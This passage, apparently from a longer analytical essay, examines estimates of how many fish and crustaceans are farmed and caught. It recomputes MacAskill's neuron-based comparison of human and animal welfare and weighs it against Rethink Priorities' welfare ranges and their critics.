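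An independent research group, Franks and colleagues, estimated slaughter weights from the maximum size of each species and got 59 to 129 billion farmed fish for 2018. Mood and colleagues estimated 76 to 167 billion for the same year. Most of the difference comes from the pond loach, a small fish farmed mainly in China. Franks and colleagues count 2.5 to 4.1 billion of them, while Mood and colleagues count 14 to 36 billion. Without the loach, the ranges are about 56 to 125 billion and 62 to 131 billion. Franks and colleagues used 48 of Fishcount's weights to calibrate their model, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy estimated 92 billion for 2016, also within Fishcount's range for those years, but its staff had studied Fishcount's estimate too.

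Between 1990 and 2019, farmed fish production grew 6.5-fold by weight and about nine-fold by number. Part of the faster growth in numbers may come from better reporting. China, the main producer of loach, yellow catfish and swamp eel, first reported these small species separately in 2003. Any farmed before then were probably included in mixed categories with a higher assumed weight. The estimates also use the same weights for every year, although some farmed fish have become heavier. The average Scottish salmon weighed 4.1 kg at slaughter in 2002 and 5.2 kg in 2019.

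Fishcount's earlier estimates had wider ranges. It first put the number of farmed fish killed in 2010 at 37 to 122 billion and now puts it at 49 to 103 billion. Its earlier estimate for 2017 was 51 to 170 billion.

### Deaths on fish farms before slaughter

None of these figures includes fish that die on farms before slaughter. If a share m of the fish on a farm die early, then

early deaths = fish slaughtered × m ÷ (1 − m)

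Mood and colleagues cite death rates from 5% for carp on some large Chinese farms to 30–50% for Nile tilapia in Asia and Africa. Norwegian salmon farms lose about 15% of their fish a year at sea. With 124 billion fish slaughtered, a worldwide rate of 5% would mean another 6.5 billion died before slaughter, and a rate of 50% would mean another 124 billion did.

Deaths in hatcheries are additional and even less certain. Published estimates of all early deaths range from 15 billion to 1 trillion a year. An estimate of about 19 billion, derived from Open Philanthropy's data, excludes hatcheries. The upper end reflects reports that China produced 600 to 700 billion young fish a year in the early 2000s, several times the number of farmed fish slaughtered worldwide. Some of the young fish may have gone to restock rivers and lakes, and the reports may be wrong.

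Farms also raise fish as food for other fish. FAO describes a system that uses 4,500 newly hatched carp to feed each mandarin fish, a predator popular in China. If every mandarin fish farm does this, the 674 million mandarin fish killed in 2019 ate about 3 trillion young carp, more than the recorded wild catch. This estimate is weak because it rests on one description of one system, but it shows how much the total would depend on whether it includes very young fish.

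### Catches that FAO doesn't record

Sea Around Us, a research project that reconstructs catches from many sources, estimates discards in 2019 at 8.4 million tonnes and unreported landings, including illegal ones, at 16.1 million tonnes. An FAO study estimated discards at 9.1 million tonnes a year for 2010–2014.

These tonnages include shellfish, and nobody has measured the average weight of the animals. If the animals were all finfish with the same average weight as the recorded catch in 2019 (41 to 81 g), the missing 24.5 million tonnes would contain another 300 to 600 billion fish. Counting the shellfish as finfish raises this estimate, but it could still be too low if the discarded fish are smaller than the ones crews keep.

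Even Sea Around Us has no figures for fish that die without reaching the deck. Some escape from a net and die of their injuries, some die after crews release them from a net in the water, and others die in lost or abandoned gear. Mood and Brooke don't estimate these deaths either.

Besides finfish, fishing boats landed an average of 5.2 million tonnes of shrimp, crabs and related crustaceans and 3.9 million tonnes of squid, octopuses and their relatives each year from 2000 to 2019.

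Farmed crustaceans far outnumber farmed fish. Fishcount estimates that 550 billion farmed crustaceans were killed in 2020 and 630 billion in 2022. Most are shrimp and prawns. In 2017, an estimated 213 to 530 billion of them were killed, compared with 37 to 60 billion crayfish and lobsters and 5 to 15 billion crabs. Rethink Priorities' estimate of 440 billion farmed shrimp a year is within the 2017 range for shrimp and prawns.

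## Weighing animals against humans in What We Owe the Future and after

In Chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill considers whether the future is likely to be good or bad, which affects how much preventing human extinction matters. As part of this, he tries to work out whether the world's total welfare is positive now, counting animals as well as people.

MacAskill begins with the 79 billion vertebrate land animals that people kill each year, an older figure than the 87.9 billion for 2024. To compare welfare, he uses the number alive at any one time, which is about three chickens and twelve farmed fish for every person. Farmed land animals also weigh 70% more in total than all humans, as Reason reports from the book. He thinks factory farms treat animals so badly that the wellbeing of farmed land animals is "decisively negative". If each animal counted as much as a person, that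 suffering could easily outweigh human happiness.

MacAskill gives each animal a moral weight (how much its welfare counts relative to a human's) in proportion to its number of neurons, which he calls "a very rough heuristic". A beetle has 50,000 neurons, a honeybee 960,000, a chicken about 200 million and a human more than 80 billion. By this measure humans outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by thirty to one, which surprised him.

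The combined welfare of humans and farmed animals could still be negative, because chickens and fish may suffer far more intensely than people are happy. MacAskill calculates that the total is negative if chickens and fish suffer at least forty times as intensely as the average human is happy, though he doesn't claim that they do. Wild fish outweigh humans seventeen to one when weighted by neuron count, and he finds it unclear whether their lives are good or bad.

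The threshold of forty applies after the neuron weighting, which divides a chicken's suffering by about 364. Without that weighting, the average chicken would need to suffer only about a ninth as intensely as the average human is happy. Whether a ratio of forty is possible depends on how bad the worst suffering can be. If it is only as bad as the greatest happiness is good, the threshold can be met only if the average person has less than 3% of the greatest possible happiness. If the worst suffering is many times worse, a ratio of forty is conceivable.

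### Recomputing thirty to one

The neuron counts come from João Fabiano's *Vertebrate neuron counts*, a background paper for the book. The table multiplies them by MacAskill's numbers of living animals. For humans, it uses 8 billion people with 80 billion neurons each.

| Animals | Alive | Neurons each | Total neurons (billion billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 80 billion | 640 |
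| Cattle | 1.5 billion | 6.1 billion | 9.2 |
| Chickens | 25 billion | 0.22 billion | 5.5 |
| Farmed fish | 100 billion | 0.05 billion | 5.0 |
| Sheep | 1 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 |
| Pigs | 1 billion | 2.2 billion | 2.2 |

The farmed animals add up to 25, so humans outweigh them by about 26 to one. Leaving out sheep gives 29 to one, and adding a billion goats gives 23 to one. MacAskill's figure of thirty to one is therefore about right given his own inputs.

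The neuron count for sheep used here corrects an apparent error. Fabiano found no count for sheep or goats, so he used the count for the springbok, an antelope with a brain of similar size, but his paper gives it as 3.1 million. He almost certainly meant 3.1 billion, since the same paper gives a small gecko 4.4 million. With 3.1 million, sheep would contribute almost nothing and the ratio would be 29 to one. The figure for cattle, the largest of the farmed totals, also comes from an antelope, the greater kudu.

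The fish figure is the weakest. Fabiano, citing Mood and Brooke, says the average farmed fish weighs 67.5 g, but he also says this weight was calculated from fish "captured globally". It is probably the weight of a wild-caught fish, since many farmed fish weigh several hundred grams. This doesn't directly affect the result, because he takes the neuron count from the brown ghost knifefish, which weighs about 10 g. It has about 100 million brain cells, and he assumes that half of them are neurons.

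He justifies using such a small fish by saying that neuron numbers rise very slowly with body weight, but some of his own data suggest otherwise. A 0.37 g rainbowfish has 4.3 million neurons, and the knifefish weighs 27 times as much and has nearly 12 times as many neurons. If the same relationship held up to 67.5 g, a farmed fish would have about 200 million neurons, almost as many as a chicken, and the overall ratio would fall to 16 to one. But the extrapolation is unreliable, because Fabiano estimates only 5.5 million neurons for the white seabream, which grows much larger than a knifefish.

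The origin of "forty" is harder to find. Chickens and farmed fish together have 10.5 billion billion neurons, and humans have about 61 times as many, so the threshold would be 61 if only those animals' suffering counted against human happiness. It falls to forty if cattle, pigs and sheep also suffer, at about 15 times the intensity of average human happiness. Alternatively, MacAskill may have used different counts from those in the paper, since Fabiano warns that his numbers may differ from the printed book. Rethink Priorities' higher estimate of 223 billion living farmed fish would lower the threshold for chickens and fish alone to 38, but its closeness to forty is probably a coincidence.

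### For and against counting neurons

MacAskill bases the heuristic on the view that the conscious experience of pain results from activity in certain neurons. If so, it shouldn't matter whether a given number of neurons is in one human or spread across four hundred chickens. Fabiano argues from intelligence instead. Many philosophers hold that an animal's cognitive capacity affects how much moral concern it deserves, and he regards neuron count as the best available proxy for that capacity. He accepts that studies of behaviour and the brain might provide better proxies for particular species, but thinks it impractical to conduct them for every vertebrate.

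Neuron counts also have practical advantages. Adam Shriver notes in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* that researchers can in principle measure them, and that using them is clearly better than ignoring animals altogether. But he argues against using them alone, and Rethink Priorities, which published his report, summarises the case in three parts.

The argument from intelligence has two weaknesses. First, how much information a brain can process depends not only on how many neurons it has but also on their connections, the distances between them and how fast they fire, and some of these factors favour small brains. Second, intelligence may not determine how much suffering matters. Few people think a child's pain counts for less because the child would score lower on a test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person in pain can think about when it will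 end.

The second part concerns the idea that more neurons produce more intense feelings. Some studies find that people with a thicker cortex in a particular region are more sensitive to pain, but others link greater pain to smaller volume in pain-related areas. After hundreds of brain-imaging experiments, researchers still cannot reliably identify pain from a scan across all conditions. The pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons.

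Finally, an animal may need some minimum number of neurons to feel pain, but that doesn't make a larger number a good measure of its abilities. Bees, with about a million neurons, can use one sense to recognise an object they know through another, and they appear to play. It is better to test for such abilities directly. Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one measure among several.

These objections are strong against a weight that rises in exact proportion to the number of neurons. MacAskill refers to *certain* neurons, but the heuristic counts all of them, including those that have nothing to do with pain. But the objections don't show that a chicken's weight should be higher by any particular amount. Rethink Priorities developed a separate method for that.

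### Welfare ranges

A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst experiences an animal can have at a moment, relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* covers 11 farmed species. The researchers searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 100 traits that might indicate how intense an animal's feelings can be, such as complex decision-making. They combined the results in several models, then adjusted them for the probability that each species is sentient and for possible differences in how fast it experiences time.

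The method assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare. It also assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. The neuron weight in the table is the animal's neuron count divided by a human's.

| Animal | Neuron weight | Welfare range (median) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.028 | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.0028 | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
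| Carp | 0.0006 | 0.089 | 0–0.568 |
| Salmon | 0.0006 | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Shrimp | about 0.000001 | 0.031 | 0–1.149 |

The median for chickens is about 120 times the neuron weight, but the neuron weight falls just inside the interval. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders, which compare the intensity of experiences at a moment and don't mean that three chickens are worth one person. A comparison of whole lives has to include lifespan, and a human lives far longer than a chicken.

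### Kyle Fish's model

In 2023 Kyle Fish, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, used these welfare ranges to estimate the total welfare of humans and common farmed animals from 1961 to 2021. For each species and year, the formula is

total welfare = number alive × welfare range × average position in that range

The average position is on a scale from −1, the worst an individual of the species can experience, to 1, the best. The human average rises from 0.4 in 1961 to 0.6 in 2021. The averages for animals rely heavily on a welfare index from Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps start charities. Kyle Fish kept them constant for all sixty years, which he considers a cautious assumption about the trend because farming has become more intensive in that time.

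He found that total welfare was positive and fairly stable for about twenty years, then fell below zero and kept falling faster, mainly because animal numbers grew. In 1961 chickens outnumbered humans by less than a billion. With about 3.1 billion people at 0.4 each, human welfare was about 1.2 billion on this scale, while chicken suffering was at most about 0.7 billion. Sixty years later there were several times as many chickens, and the number of farmed fish and shrimp had grown from less than the human population to more than ten times that population.

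The next table applies the formula to recent numbers from MacAskill, except for the shrimp figure of 230 billion, which comes from Rethink Priorities. It assigns every farmed fish the welfare range of a salmon. One unit in the last column equals a billion people at the top of the scale.

| Animals | Alive (billion) | Welfare range | Average position | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | +4.8 |
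| Chickens | 25 | 0.332 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
| Shrimp | 230 | 0.031 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| Farmed fish | 100 | 0.056 | −0.44 | −2.5 |
| Pigs | 1 | 0.515 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Cattle and sheep | 2.5 | 0.332 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The sum is about −5.0. Removing any one kind of animal leaves it negative: −2.2 without shrimp, −2.6 without fish and −0.9 without chickens. Without both shrimp and fish it is +0.3, so the negative result depends on counting at least one of them. The shrimp estimate is the least certain. At the 95th percentile of their welfare range, shrimp would contribute −106, more than twenty times total human welfare, and at the 5th percentile they would contribute nothing.

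Errors in the number of animals change the sum much less. Lowering the chicken stock to the corrected 16.7 billion moves it from −5.0 to −3.7. Raising farmed fish to 223 billion moves it from −5.0 to −8.1, a larger change than the uncertainty in Fishcount's yearly estimates would cause. Neither changes the sign, but replacing the welfare ranges with neuron weights, with everything else unchanged, brings the sum to +4.7. There would then have to be about 46 times as many farmed animals to cancel out human welfare.

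The animals' average positions within their welfare ranges matter too. If their lives were neutral on average, the size of those ranges would make no difference. The model also treats a species' best and worst experiences as equally far from neutral. This excludes a possibility MacAskill left open, that the worst suffering is many times more intense than ordinary happiness.

### Who sets the weights

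Jeff Kaufman, another writer in the movement, objected to Kyle Fish's model in *Weighing Animal Worth* (2023). Kaufman suspects that most people who study the moral weight of animals in depth already valued animals unusually highly, and that junior researchers absorb the views of these colleagues. This bias would matter little to a charity choosing between helping chickens and helping shrimp, but it would matter a lot in comparisons between animals and humans. He predicts that a research group without the bias would reach much lower weights. He found that Kyle Fish's total would be roughly flat over the sixty years if the weights were three times lower, and would rise if they were ten times lower.

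A threefold change is small by the standards of this research. Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting hedonism could reduce its estimates for animals by about two-thirds. In the table above, halving all the animal weights is enough to bring the sum almost to zero.

Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, replied that he is an unlikely partisan for animals. He has written a book criticising arguments for veganism and has defended the view that human welfare counts for more than animal welfare. He attributes the high weights to hedonism, under which very low weights for animals are hard to justify. Rethink Priorities' co-chief executive, who did none of the research, said he had first valued a year of human life at about 300 times a year of chicken life, if chickens are sentient, but lowered this to about three times after reading the reports. Kaufman answered that even 300 was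 probably an unusually pro-animal starting point, though he became less sure after reading about surveys of the public's views.

Other critics pointed out that the same suspicion could apply to people who work on global poverty, or any other advocates. They also argued that most people grow up eating animals, which gives them a reason to set the weights too low. Kaufman accepts that everyone is biased on some topics. He wants sceptics to produce their own weights and then work through the disagreements with Rethink Priorities' researchers. Until someone does, his prediction is a reason to trust the published weights less, but it doesn't provide better ones.

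The estimates have changed somewhat since. Fischer's book *Weighing Animal Welfare* calls its results "tentative, proof-of-concept". It puts shrimp at 8% of a human instead of 3.1%, which would lower the sum in the table from −5.0 to about −9.5. For chickens, *How important is animal welfare as an issue?* cites values of 3%, 95% and 100% from different methods and uses an average of 40%. Chickens would contribute −0.4 to the sum at 3% and −12.5 at 100%.

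In the latest criticism, *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, James Brobin (2026) objects that the method records many traits as simply present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo can both count as "social" although the bonobo's social life is probably far more complex. He also objects that a species can get a low score because nobody has studied it. Fischer agreed with these points and described the models as "toy models" that no one should trust on their own. He added that more research would probably raise the figures for fish, while measuring traits by degree would lower some others.

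A comment by Vasco Grilo on Brobin's essay offers a simple way to see how far apart the two approaches are. Suppose that

moral weight = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)^k

This formula is MacAskill's heuristic when k = 1, and it counts every animal as much as a human when k = 0. Grilo found that k = 0.188, which gives a chicken a weight of 0.33, fits the welfare ranges in Fischer's book quite well. With the animal numbers and average positions in the table above, the total changes from negative to positive when k reaches just under 0.4. Nobody has direct evidence of what k should be, or even that a formula of this kind is right.

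### Wild animals and the size of the gap

Heather Browning and Walter Veit, in *Longtermism and Animals* (2025), criticise MacAskill for giving animals only one subsection of a chapter. Longtermism, which his book popularised, holds that our actions matter most for their effect on the long-term future. Browning and Veit argue that if that future matters because so many people will live in it, it should also matter because of the even larger number of animals. Citing Shriver, they call weighting animals by neuron count "unconvincing", and they argue that animals will probably outweigh humans by several orders of magnitude unless each animal's weight is extremely low.

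It is much more plausible that wild animals collectively outweigh humans than that farmed animals do. MacAskill's figures give about 16 farmed vertebrates per person, so humans would outweigh them if their average weight were below one-sixteenth of a human's. Browning and Veit's figures give more than 100,000 vertebrates per person, nearly all of them in the sea. Fabiano estimates that an average wild fish has 20 million neurons, so weighting by neuron count gives it about 1/4,000 of a human's weight. At that weight, the quadrillion fish that Browning and Veit estimate live in the sea would still outweigh humanity by about 31 to one.

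The ratio of wild fish neurons to human neurons depends on how many wild fish there are. MacAskill's ratio of seventeen to one implies about 550 trillion fish with 20 million neurons each, while the range of 125 to 354 trillion fish that Tomasik cites gives between 4 and 11 to one. Fabiano calculates that fish have 91.3% of all vertebrate neurons and humans 4%, or about 23 to one. Wild fish have more neurons in total than humans on all of these estimates, so the neuron heuristic doesn't favour humans here.

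It is harder to say whether wild fish have good lives. Many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die, and some writers infer that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. Browning and Veit doubt this, although they think suffering in the wild is widespread. They also accept that helping humans may often be the better priority, provided the calculation includes animals. At seventeen to one, wild fish would cancel out human happiness if their lives were on average a seventeenth as bad, relative to their capacity, as human lives are good.
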